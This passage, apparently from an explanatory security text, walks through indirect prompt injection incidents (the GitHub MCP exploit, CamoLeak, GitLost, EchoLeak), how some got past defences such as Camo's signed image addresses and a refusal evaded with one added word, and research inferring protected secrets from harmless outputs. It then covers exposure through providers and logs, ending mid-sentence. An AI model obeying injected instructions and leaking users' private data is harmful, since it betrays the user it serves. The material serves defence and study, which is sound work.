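The travel form in GapLeak only suggested that an agent might share more than necessary. The caterer's email to Dana goes further and ends with an instruction for automated assistants to include the full event budget in their reply. Dana didn't write that instruction and may never notice it, but the assistant reads it in the same context window as her request. If the assistant obeys, the caterer will know the company's budget before quoting a price.

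Hiding instructions that make a model send context data to an attacker is a form of prompt injection. Researchers call it indirect when the instructions reach the model inside an email, a web page or a file. The attacker may not have an account on the product, and the victim is usually the person using it.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on websites. Websites would paste a visitor's text into a database command, so a visitor could type something that the database ran as a further command. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent fix, because instructions and data reach them in a single sequence of tokens.

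### The lethal trifecta

Whether a model that follows an attacker's instructions can leak data depends on what the rest of the system allows. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The table shows how they apply to Dana's assistant and the salary file.

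| Can read the salary file | Reads the attacker's email | Can send data out | What the attacker can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The salaries |
| No | Yes | Yes | A reply with no salaries in it |
| Yes | No | Yes | Nothing, because the attacker cannot instruct the assistant |
| Yes | Yes | No | Nothing, though Dana may get a misleading answer |

Removing any one condition stops this route, even if the model follows every hidden instruction, but data can still leak in other ways. The agents in Glow's PixelLeak investigation published internal screenshots with no attacker involved, and an assistant that cannot send anything out can still show Dana a file she should not see.

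The first condition covers everything the agent can open, including files it has not opened yet. An agent that has read only a public bug report already meets this condition if the injected text can direct it to a private file. A product can also come to meet all three conditions gradually as someone adds tools. A calendar tool gives the agent access to private data, and a web browser both brings in text from strangers and provides a way to send data out, because it can request any address.

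### Links, images, comments and other ways out

A web address can carry data as well as identify a page, and the server that receives a request usually logs the full address. If injected text causes a model to write a link to the attacker's server with salary figures in the address, the attacker can read those figures in the server's log after the user clicks the link.

Images don't require a click, because a browser requests them as soon as it displays the answer. In *GitHub Copilot Chat*, Willison lists ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM among the products that had this weakness. In 2024, GitHub addressed it in Copilot Chat, its programming assistant, by blocking images from untrusted domains.

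An agent can post the data in a public comment, which the attacker can read without running a server. An agent with access to email or chat could send the data to the attacker directly. Other tool calls can carry data less obviously, for example in a search query, which goes to the company that runs the search service, or in the description of a calendar event with an outside guest.

### The GitHub MCP demonstration

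GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. On a public repository, outsiders can usually open an issue, a post that reports a bug or asks for a change. GitHub also publishes an MCP server with tools for reading and changing repositories.

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed how an issue could turn those tools against their user. The company's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones belonging to the same user. The researchers opened an issue in the public repository and put instructions in it. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, through Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues.

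The agent used the user's own GitHub account, so it could open everything the user could. It loaded the issue into its context window and followed the instructions in it, reading the private repositories and opening a pull request in the public one. This exposed the name of a private project and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. Limiting the agent to the user's permissions did not protect this data, because the user was allowed to read it.

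Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls. A user who had asked the agent to look at some issues might have wondered why it wanted to open a private repository, but only if they read the request.

The MCP server had worked as designed. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server alone, and recommended restricting the agent to one repository per session. In August 2025, GitHub added a partial safeguard that scans tool calls involving public repositories for credentials, to stop agents from pasting keys into them (GitHub, 2025). That would help if a private repository contained an API key in a familiar format, but the scanner would presumably miss a salary or a plan to emigrate, because neither has such a format.

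### CamoLeak

In June 2025, Omer Mayraz of Legit Security found a way to steal private code through Copilot Chat on GitHub's website, and he disclosed it that October. GitHub lets people put hidden comments in the description of a pull request, and Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that Copilot read them. The project's owner received the usual notification of the pull request, without the hidden text.

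When another user asked Copilot to explain the pull request, Mayraz's instructions entered that user's context window. Copilot had that user's permissions, so it could also search their private repositories and add the contents to the context window. In tests, Mayraz obtained the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project and the results of a search for AWS keys.

Getting the data out was harder, because GitHub's pages allow the browser to load images only from GitHub's own domains. To display images from other sites, GitHub fetches them through a proxy called Camo, which accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed in advance. A model therefore can't send stolen text through Camo by putting it in a new address. Mayraz found that a series of images with signed addresses could still carry the stolen text, even though no single address contained it. The images were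 invisible in the chat.

Legit Security rated the flaw 9.6 out of 10 for severity and reports that GitHub had fixed it by 14 August 2025 by turning off images in Copilot Chat altogether. That stopped the attack from sending data out automatically, but it would not by itself prevent hidden text from influencing Copilot's answers. Mayraz had also shown that hidden text could make Copilot recommend a malicious software package.

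### GitLost

GitHub later designed its Agentic Workflows with attacks of this kind in mind, using isolated containers and keeping keys out of the agent's reach. On 6 July 2026, Sasi Levi, who leads research at Noma Security's Noma Labs, described in *GitLost* how a public issue could still make one of these workflows publish a private file.

The workflow in the test ran whenever an issue was assigned. It read the issue's title and text, and it could post a comment in reply and read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones. Levi's team opened an issue that looked like a follow-up from a sales executive after a customer meeting. When an automatic process assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README file, which introduces a project, from one public and one private repository and posted both files in a public comment.

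The permissions in this case belonged to the workflow, not to the attacker or anyone using the agent. According to ipenewsletter, they came from an optional access token that could read every repository in the organisation. Noma owned all the repositories in the test, so no outside company lost data.

GitHub's other protections did not stop the attack. The agent had no direct permission to change anything, but the workflow's author had allowed it to post comments, and the attack needed only a comment. The firewall did not help because the data never left GitHub. Expert Insights reports that Copilot refused the instruction when it appeared alone, but complied after the researchers added one word that made it look like a continuation of the existing task.

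Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that Noma proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, and that GitHub had not added it. GitHub did not respond to questions from The Register.

### A flaw in the model or in the settings

The Next Web describes GitLost as a flaw with "no code fix". A workflow that answers issues has to read them, and the model cannot reliably tell a stranger's request from its operator's instructions. GitHub could train the model to refuse the wording Levi used, but the next attacker would try different wording.

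Expert Insights instead calls the workflow misconfigured and "over-permissioned", and GitHub's documentation supports this view. According to GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations*, a workflow that reads other repositories needs explicit authentication, so someone has to give it a credential such as a personal access token. Levi's workflow had both such a token and permission to comment publicly. If an organisation removes either one, no private file will appear in the comment, even if the model follows the injected instruction exactly.

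The second reading is more useful to someone running a workflow, because it identifies settings they can change the same day. But it makes the workflow's author solely responsible for preventing the leak, and each setting looks reasonable by itself. A support bot has to comment on issues, and it may give better answers if it can read related code. GitHub is better placed to notice the combination of settings, because it has a record of which repositories are private and where a comment will appear.

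GitHub appears to have moved in this direction. On 12 July 2026, six days after Levi's report, it merged a change that lets a workflow's author opt out of default protections against moving data from private to public places. Workflows in a strict mode cannot switch the protections off completely. The change does not mention GitLost, so only the timing suggests a connection. Protections of this kind track labels on data, and they are a code fix for the leak even if the model remains as easy to trick as before.

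When GitHub released Agentic Workflows to all its customers on 28 October, it added further options, including enclaves, which are isolated environments meant to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). However, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the standard protections do not cover workflows whose authors grant direct write permissions or add custom jobs.

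GitHub's current product page includes a diagram of the lethal trifecta and presents the product as cutting off all three conditions. In the diagram, GitHub writes that private data "means secrets and credentials". Keeping credentials in a separate proxy protects those, but it doesn't protect a private document that the workflow's author has allowed the agent to read.

### EchoLeak

Email makes the attacker's job even easier, since anyone who knows an address can put text in the inbox. EchoLeak, a flaw that the research group Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could be exploited with a single email. Reddy and Gujral call it a "zero-click" attack in *EchoLeak*, meaning the victim did not have to click anything. The email presumably had no effect until Copilot retrieved it while answering some other question.

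EchoLeak put the victim's own files and messages at risk because Copilot searches with its user's permissions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attack could extract any data in Copilot's context window. Willison groups it with attacks that hide stolen data in a web address. These usually require the victim to follow a link, but EchoLeak sent the data automatically.

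Microsoft already had two defences against this. One was a classifier, a program that tries to recognise injected instructions, and the other removed links from Copilot's answers. Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack evaded both. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May. Microsoft says no attacker obtained user data this way, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

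### Which defences depend on the model

Some defences use fixed rules to decide whether an action goes ahead, while others rely on a model's judgement. The attacker's wording can change the model's judgement but not the result of a fixed rule. The table compares the defences using GitLost.

| Defence | What decides | Effect on GitLost |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding text by author | Fixed rules | Would have hidden an outsider's issue from the agent |
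| Limiting repositories | Fixed rules | Would have kept the private repository closed |
| Blocking network destinations | Fixed rules | None, because the data went to a page on GitHub |
| Reviewing writes | Fixed rules, a second model or a person | Would have depended on the reviewer recognising private text |
| Training models to resist | The model's judgement | Failed after the researchers added one word |

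### Excluding text by author

GitHub's version of author filtering, called integrity filtering, ranks text by who wrote it and whether a maintainer, someone who runs the project, has endorsed it. According to *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from the company's research group GitHub Next, changes that maintainers have merged into the project rank highest. Next comes text from the project's owners, members and collaborators, along with everything in private repositories, then text from other contributors, then text from accounts with no history on the project. Text from blocked users ranks last.

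A workflow's author sets the lowest rank of content the agent may read, and software removes everything below it from tool results. For example, an agent that reviews code might read only merged changes. The filter does not rely on detecting malicious instructions, so disguising one as a routine request does not help it get through.

This filtering also hides harmless text from the same people. A workflow that sorts bug reports from the public is of little use if it can read only reports from the project's own staff. For such jobs, GitHub Next suggests admitting contributors but excluding accounts with no history. A patient attacker could presumably qualify by making a small, genuine contribution first. Filtering would also limit Dana's assistant, which can't answer the caterer without reading the caterer's email.

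Trusted people can also let bad text through. Maintainers can raise an issue's rank by adding a label or, if the workflow allows it, a thumbs-up. A maintainer could approve a helpful-looking comment that contains hidden text like that used in CamoLeak. A maintainer who copies a customer's message into a new issue would give the customer's words a maintainer's rank. GitHub Next acknowledges that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account also gets that rank, and that the filter cannot prevent leaks between repositories because it checks how trustworthy text is, not how secret it is.

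### Limits on repositories and destinations

Another defense is to keep private data from the agent by limiting which repositories it can open. Invariant Labs proposes a rule under which software records the first repository an agent uses in a session and blocks calls to any other. With this rule, the agent in its demonstration could still have read and obeyed the malicious issue, but the call to open a private repository would have failed. Invariant Labs offers a product that enforces such rules, though the check itself is a simple comparison of names. A similar setting in GitHub's workflows can restrict an agent to one repository or to public ones.

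This is probably the most dependable defence for agents that work on public projects, because many of their tasks involve only one repository. It is less suitable for agents that compare or update several projects. The rule also covers only repositories, not the agent's other tools, so an agent that can also read email could still copy a private message into a public issue.

A firewall can refuse every request to a server that is not on an approved list, which stops an agent from sending data straight to an attacker. However, an approved site may pass the data on. Camo, which belonged to GitHub, fetched outside images as it was designed to, and this carried the requests to Mayraz's server. In GitLost, the attacker would read the data on the approved site itself. An operator therefore has to consider what each approved service can publish or forward, as well as who owns it.

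### Reviewing what the agent writes

A product can also check an agent's output before it takes effect. GitHub's workflows apply only the kinds of change that the workflow's author has declared. This rule would stop an agent from opening a pull request in a workflow that allows only comments, but it doesn't restrict what those comments contain.

According to GitHub, the second model checks proposed changes for leaked secrets and malicious code. An ordinary private document is neither, so the model might approve a change that contains one even when it is working well. The model also reads text that the attacker has influenced, so the attacker could mislead it too.

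Rojas reports that workflow authors can require a person to approve changes before they take effect. A reviewer would have had a good chance of catching GitLost because the private text was visible in the proposed comment, but they would have needed to know that the text came from a private repository, which the comment might not have mentioned. A bot that waits for approval before every reply also saves much less work, which is why the "Always Allow" setting in Claude Desktop is popular.

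Reviewing a model's answer can't prevent a leak if the data is sent before anyone can read it. A victim of CamoLeak would have seen an ordinary answer, but the browser would already have leaked the data by requesting the images.

### Training models to resist

Developers train models to treat instructions in tool results as information rather than orders. The user doesn't lose access or have to give extra approvals, and the training can help even when a task requires all three conditions.

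Invariant Labs' attack on Claude 4 Opus succeeded with fairly simple injected text, but that model is now several generations old, so the result is poor evidence about current models. GitLost is more recent, and the model refused at first. OpenAI's warning about instructions in the files that GPT-6 Astra reads also suggests that the problem persists.

As with system prompt extraction, a small failure rate adds up over many attempts, and opening an issue is free. If a model ignores 99.9% of injected instructions, 1,000 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Maintainers would notice 1,000 strange issues in one project, but an attacker could open one in each of 1,000 projects with similar workflows. An attacker who finds wording that works on one project, as Levi did, could also reuse it on others that run the same model.

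Dana's assistant can do its job without meeting all three conditions at once, even though it has to read the caterer's email, look up the budget and send a reply. The software could answer Dana's budget question in one context window and draft the reply to the caterer in another that contains only the email and the number of guests. If the second window has no tools for opening company records, the model can't reveal the full event budget there, even if it follows the sentence asking for it.

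## What a model's harmless answers reveal about a secret

The caterer's email can succeed only if Dana's assistant writes the budget down, but some attacks work even when the model never writes the secret. Because the whole context window affects each token a model writes, a secret there can slightly change an answer about something else. Someone who collects enough answers, and knows how the model behaves with different secrets, may be able to infer which one is in the context window. A filter that searches the answers for the secret would not detect this.

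Researchers from Meta, Berkeley and Google DeepMind tested this on eight commercial models in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, August 2026).

### Earlier work on recovering prompts

Researchers already knew that a model's output can reveal its prompt. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) reconstructed hidden prompts from next-token probabilities, which some services show to developers. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) needed only the text of normal answers. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) combined probabilities over several tokens, which in one case raised the share of prompts recovered exactly from 17% to 60%. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) used only text, recovering a user's prompt from one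 answer and a system prompt from several.

In most of this work, the hidden prompt visibly shapes the answer. For example, a reader can guess from a lentil soup recipe that someone asked for one. Fairoze and colleagues tried to detect secrets that should have no effect on the answer. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* has a similar aim. It uses harmless questions and a weaker model as a stand-in for the target, and reports success rates of up to 80% on models that handle both images and text.

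### The inference game

Fairoze and colleagues define leakage through a game:

1. A referee draws a context at random, for example a confidentiality instruction followed by a random number, and hides it from the attacker.
2. The attacker chooses a prompt from a permitted set, such as requests for random numbers.
3. The model answers with the hidden context in its window, and the attacker sees only the text. Steps 2 and 3 repeat *k* times.
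4. The attacker guesses whether the context has a certain property, such as a secret that begins with 4 or a note about a pregnancy.

If the attacker guesses right more often than someone who never saw the answers, the answers contain information about the context. The attacker can also combine yes-or-no guesses to recover a whole value, and seven correct guesses are enough to identify one number out of 100.

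The attacker prepares by using the same public model. He writes his own confidentiality instruction, inserts secrets of his own choosing and records the answers, so he always knows which secret produced which answer. From these records he estimates P(*r* | *p*, *s*), the probability of answer *r* to prompt *p* when the secret is *s*. Once he has the victim's answers, he computes

L(*s*) = P(*r*₁ | *p*₁, *s*) × P(*r*₂ | *p*₂, *s*) × … × P(*r*ₖ | *p*ₖ, *s*)

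for each possible secret and picks the one with the highest value. Nobody can list every possible answer with its probability, so in practice Fairoze and colleagues trained small language models as decoders, which read an answer and estimate each digit of the secret.

### The missing number

A simplified case shows how an answer can give away a number it never contains. Suppose an operator tells a model to protect the number 47. When a user asks for random two-digit numbers, the model produces the other 99 strings from 00 to 99 with equal probability and never produces 47. The user counts which numbers have appeared. After *k* outputs, the chance that any particular permitted number is still missing is (98/99)ᵏ, so the expected number of permitted values that are missing by accident is

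99 × (98/99)ᵏ.

This falls below one after 453 outputs. At 20 numbers per answer, the user would need 23 answers, none of which would look suspicious.

Channel entropy measures how much uncertainty about the secret remains. A decoder assigns a probability to each possible digit in each position. Channel entropy is the average of −log₂ *q* for each position, summed over all positions, where *q* is the probability the decoder gave to the correct digit. For a random two-digit secret, a decoder that has learned nothing gives every digit a probability of 1/10, so the channel entropy is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. A perfect decoder brings it to 0, and one that gives high probabilities to wrong digits can push it above 6.64. In the example with 47, about 13 permitted numbers would still not have appeared after 200 outputs. The secret could then be any of about 14 numbers, which leaves log₂ 14, or about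 3.8 bits.

Real models do not choose numbers evenly, which gives decoders more evidence about the secret. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. If the secret were the number a model picks most often, a few answers might be enough to show that the model was avoiding it. Models trained to follow instructions also tend not to repeat numbers within a list, according to *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025). A model that never repeated a number would give all 99 permitted numbers in 99 outputs, and the one missing number would be the secret.

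### Results on eight models

For the main test, Fairoze and colleagues put a random one-, two-, four- or eight-digit number in the system prompt with an instruction to keep it completely private. They drew 1,000 secrets for each model and length, collected ten answers to each of 18 prompts, and set aside a tenth of the secrets for testing. None of the eight models revealed the secret in response to any of 160 direct requests, including requests to repeat the whole system prompt.

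The decoders nevertheless recovered every two-digit test secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows their best results on two-digit secrets for five models. Guessing would get 10% of digits right and leave 6.64 bits of uncertainty about the secret.

| Model | Digits recovered | Channel entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0.54 bits |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2.06 bits |
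| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 2.94 bits |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 3.09 bits |
| Grok 4 | 94.5% | 5.21 bits |

A decoder can be right every time and still leave some entropy, because the measure also reflects its confidence. If it gives each correct digit a probability of one half and every other digit a lower probability, it always picks the right number but still scores two bits.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also leaked substantially. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked little about longer secrets. They left 6.62 and 6.52 bits of uncertainty, respectively, about two-digit secrets, and the decoders did no better than chance on secrets of four or more digits. Both models still leaked one-digit secrets, which the decoders identified 37% of the time on GPT-5.4 nano and 99% on Grok 4.1 Fast.

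The best attacks recovered all four digits of a secret number in 82% of cases on Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attack on Opus was adaptive. After guessing the first digit, it asked for random numbers beginning with that digit, then guessed the remaining digits the same way. Without adaptive prompts, recovery on Opus was 44%. On Gemini, the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed prompts.

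Missing numbers alone cannot explain the four-digit results. By the same calculation as before, an attacker would need about 92,000 outputs to find one gap among 10,000 values, but in the adaptive attack they request only about 100 numbers per digit. A gap could expose the last digit, when only ten candidates remain, but is very unlikely to expose the first. The models presumably also produce fewer numbers that resemble the secret, or their outputs change in some other way that the decoder learns. With eight-digit secrets on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the decoders found the first digit every time but only 41% of all digits. If errors in different positions were independent, the decoders would recover fewer than one in 1,000 secrets in full.

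These results are best cases because, for each model and length, Fairoze and colleagues report the prompt, number of answers and decoder that worked best. For two-digit secrets, the decoders had also seen every test value in training, which is fair because an attacker can try all 100 values in advance. As a control, the researchers trained identical decoders on shuffled secrets, and the advantage almost disappeared.

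How much an answer leaks depends heavily on the prompt. Requests for lists or grids of numbers of the same length as the secret leaked the most, while recipes, quizzes and creative paragraphs leaked almost nothing about two-digit secrets. With one-digit secrets, however, the researchers found leaks in answers to 178 real user requests. They removed every digit from the answers and trained decoders on the remaining text. For Claude Opus 4.6, a decoder that used text embeddings identified the secret digit in 61% of cases, against 10% by chance. For GPT-5.4, the best clue was the length of the answer. All six models in this test leaked to some extent through features other than digits.

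### Inferring which memories a model has read

Fairoze and colleagues also used the invented personal memories in CIMemories. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 random subsets of 15 memories from one person's profile and had it write ordinary messages. They then trained a classifier to predict whether a given memory had been in the context window. They did not train it to recover what the memory said.

A method's advantage is the share of present memories it detects minus the share of absent ones it wrongly reports. The classifier's advantage was 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a language model that looked for memories stated in the text. In one example, an email explained a drop in productivity and mentioned four days of leave for court appearances, which both methods detected. The model that wrote the email had also read that the person admitted reading two books about adoption. The classifier detected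 that memory too, although the email never mentioned the books.

The classifier's advantage of 0.319 is real evidence that unmentioned memories affect answers, but a poor basis for conclusions about one person. It detected 64% of the memories that were present and wrongly reported 32% of those that were absent. If a memory were present half the time, one in three of the classifier's positive guesses would be wrong. When the researchers made the classifier as cautious as the text-reading judge, it detected 14.0% of present memories, compared with the judge's 8.2%.

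In a separate, active attack, Fairoze and colleagues manipulated the model instead of reading its harmless answers. They extracted complete Social Security numbers from test agents in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Evidence for suppression

Fairoze and colleagues propose that much of the leakage comes from suppression, a model's tendency to avoid producing a value it was told to protect. They measure it as

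1 − P(secret) / P(uniform),

where P(secret) is how often the protected number appears among the numbers of that length in the model's answers, and P(uniform) is how often it would appear if the model chose evenly. The model in the example with 47 scores 1, and a model that ignores the secret scores 0.

One test placed several other numbers of the same length in the context. On four models, the decoders recovered the protected number far more often than chance, but the others no more often than chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro never produced the protected number, and Claude Opus 4.6 produced it two to 11 times less often than the other numbers. This is good evidence that the leak comes from protecting the number, because all the numbers were in the same context.

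Across the eight models, suppression also rises with leakage, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of that correlation comes from the difference between models that leak and models that don't. Claude Opus 4.6 leaks more than GPT-5.4 but suppresses less (0.63 versus 0.69).

In a more direct test, Fairoze and colleagues trained decoders on answers given under their standard instruction, then used them on answers given under other instructions. The strongest instruction was a long formal policy that labeled the number classified and prohibited the model from revealing, encoding or confirming it. The weakest included a single line ending "Keep it private" and a note at the end of a memory file. The table shows the percentage of digits the decoders recovered from two-digit secrets, where chance is 10%.

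| Model | Formal policy | Standard instruction | Single line | Memory file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 43% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 42% | 17% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30% | 23% | 24% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 70% | 69% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6% | 5% | 5% | 4% |

On four of the models, the most forceful instruction made the number easier to recover. Gemini 3.1 Pro suppressed the number almost completely and leaked at about the same rate under every instruction. Some of the low figures may make casual wording look safer than it is, because a decoder trained on one instruction could miss the pattern another produces. That can't explain why Opus leaked more under the formal policy than under the instruction its decoder was trained on. But only ten secrets were tested, so small differences mean little.

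Training seems to strengthen the effect. For OLMo-3-32B-Think, whose developers published versions from several stages of training, channel entropy for two-digit secrets fell from 2.91 bits before instruction training to 1.37 bits at the end. Even before instruction training, entropy was far below 6.64 bits. The model had not yet learned to follow instructions at that stage, so it was probably not leaking mainly because it obeyed one.

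### A model that leaks by repeating the secret

A secret can change an answer in ways other than suppression. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put four-digit PINs in the context of small open models and asked for lists of random even numbers. Their attacker has the model's weights, so he can insert each candidate PIN into the prompt and calculate how probable the observed lists would be, without training a decoder. With about 20 lists per PIN, this method recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly from Qwen3-8B, after the researchers had discarded every list containing the PIN or a close variant.

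Qwen3-8B included the PIN in about 2% of its lists, at least ten times the rate expected by chance. It favoured the secret, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided it, which may explain why stricter instructions had the opposite effect here. Bhardwaj and colleagues asked a decoder to choose among four PINs and no PIN, so chance was 20%. The decoder was right 79% of the time under the ordinary instruction, 50% when the prompt told the model to act as if no password existed, and 44% when it warned of an audit for leaks. These instructions also differed from the formal policy in what they asked for. Two of them told the model to ignore the password or keep it from influencing the numbers, while the formal policy focused on not revealing it.

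Other research also finds mixed effects. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why models use words they were told to avoid. In just over a quarter of these failures, naming the forbidden word had raised its probability. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept can still be recovered from a model's internal state after an instruction to suppress it, though less easily than after an ordinary mention. An attacker can use a change in either direction, as long as it depends on the secret.

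### What an attacker would need

The caterer would have trouble using any of this against Dana's company. He would have to know which model the assistant uses and get the assistant to send him many answers, preferably lists of random numbers. An assistant that answers email might comply, but Dana or a colleague would probably question the requests.

He would also need to know the secret's length, because the decoder produces a fixed number of digits. Fairoze and colleagues did not test secrets that contain letters, such as the API key EXAMPLE-5512. They tested random numbers, but a real PIN may be someone's birthday, which could make it easier or harder to recover.

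The operator must also have told the model to protect that specific value, because a general request for discretion gives the model no particular number to avoid. When the researchers listed a two-digit secret in a memory file among many other numbers, full recovery fell from 49% to 1% on GPT-5.4 and from 38% to 3% on Claude Opus 4.6, where guessing would succeed 1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was unaffected, at about 60%. With four-digit secrets and no adaptive prompts, neither Opus nor Gemini exceeded 2.3% in any arrangement, which is still hundreds of times better than chance but far below the headline figure of 82%.

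Cost is less of an obstacle. Preparing the basic two-digit attack cost $7.26 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and $134.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the adaptive four-digit attack on Opus cost about $5,000. The attacker pays once and can reuse the decoder against any product that runs the same model. The attacker prepares the decoder through their own account, so the victim sees only the final questions.

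The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and nobody has published the same test on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Fairoze and colleagues suggest that more capable models leak more, because models with higher public ratings produced less varied digits. But that correlation is based on only eight models and loses statistical significance if either of two particular models is left out, so it is weak evidence of how newer models behave. The memory result is even more limited because it comes from one invented person and one model.

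### Training answers not to depend on the secret

To stop the leak completely, each possible answer would need to have the same probability regardless of the secret. In the example with 47, the model would produce 47 as often as any other number. That requirement conflicts with the usual instruction never to output the secret, and a filter that deleted 47 from each list would create the gap the attacker is looking for.

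For random numbers, software can largely avoid the problem by generating the list itself and inserting it into the answer without passing it through the model. Developers can also train models to choose more evenly. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) presented an early method. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models on requests for numbers from stated distributions. The typical error fell by a factor of two to four, including on kinds of distribution not in the training data, though some models got worse at arithmetic. Neither method was designed to protect secrets. A model could learn to choose evenly in an empty context and still avoid 47 when told to protect it, so the training would need to include protected values.

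Bhardwaj and colleagues instead added random noise to the probabilities of number tokens. Exact recovery fell from four of six PINs to one, and to none with stronger noise. They caution that the runs with and without noise also used different numerical precision, so the noise may not explain the whole drop.

Free-text secrets are much harder to protect. A developer can list all 100 two-digit numbers and train the model to treat them equally, but cannot list every health detail or family dispute that a memory might contain, or every sentence it might influence. Small effects also add up, because the information an answer reveals is the sum of what each token adds, given the tokens before it. An average of 0.001 bits per token comes to one bit over 1,000 tokens, which is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely.

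Research on bias shows that this training can be difficult even when the irrelevant detail is known. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender, in cases where it should not affect the answer. Its most direct method penalised the model when its next-token probabilities differed between the two versions. This worked well on tests with fixed choices, but in open-ended answers the two responses began alike and then diverged. A method that compared the quality of whole answers did better, but none of the methods fully prevented the differences from growing during training. A four-digit secret would require keeping the model consistent across 10,000 versions of the prompt instead of two.

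*DP-Fusion* (2025) has an operator mark the sensitive tokens, then provably limits how much they can influence the output while the model is writing. It works for free text and does not require a list of possible secrets, but the operator has to mark the right tokens. A tighter limit also leaves the model less able to use the marked text. This is acceptable for an API key, which the model has no reason to read, but it is a loss for Dana's note about overnight flights, which is in the window to influence her travel plans.

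## Exposure through providers, logs and caches

The companies that process Dana's request receive the whole context window as readable text, whatever the model answers. They can therefore read the secret directly, whereas an outsider who has only the model's harmless answers must infer it from them.

### The path of a prompt

Dana's question about the Lisbon budget may pass through several companies' machines:

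1. Her browser encrypts the message and sends it to the assistant's application. The application decrypts it, assembles the context window and usually saves the conversation so that she can return to it.
2. The application may send the window to a routing service such as OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection. The router decrypts the request, chooses a host and encrypts the request again for the next stage.
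3. The host, also called an inference provider, decrypts the request and runs the model. Some hosts run models they made themselves, while others run open models or pass the request to yet another company.
4. The host may keep intermediate results in a cache, a temporary store that saves it from repeating the same work.
5. The answer returns along the same route. At any stage, software may write the request and the answer to a log, for example to investigate faults or detect abuse.

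Encryption protects the text only while it moves between these stages. Every company along the way can see the entire prompt and response, as the security company Dragos points out in research summarised by anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

Users often don't know who these companies are. Someone who types a question into the note-taking product Notion may never have heard of Fireworks AI, a model host. But *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a security incident at Fireworks exposed some Notion AI chats.

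### What zero data retention covers

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's promise not to store prompts and responses once a request is processed. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI makes this promise to eligible developers and says its staff cannot review the content. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for review and reporting. OpenRouter defines ZDR as "no routine storage" and makes a similar exception. Its middle tier, Safety Retention, limits the reasons for keeping data but lets a host store requests that have not been flagged as suspicious.

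Hosts have a reason to keep data because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic required business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let their data be kept for 30 days. OpenAI was testing an alternative, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests and sends the company only a narrow safety signal.

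On OpenRouter, opting out of training excludes hosts that train on prompts but still allows hosts that store them. A developer who wants only zero-data-retention (ZDR) hosts has to turn on a separate setting, and still has to rely on each host's own account of what it does with the text.

### Two million planted secrets

Dragos found a way to test those promises. HD Moore, its chief research officer, published the results on 19 November 2026. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored ZDR settings, after his team planted canaries in about two million prompts. A canary is a unique fake secret, planted so that any use of it shows where it leaked. The study worked as follows:

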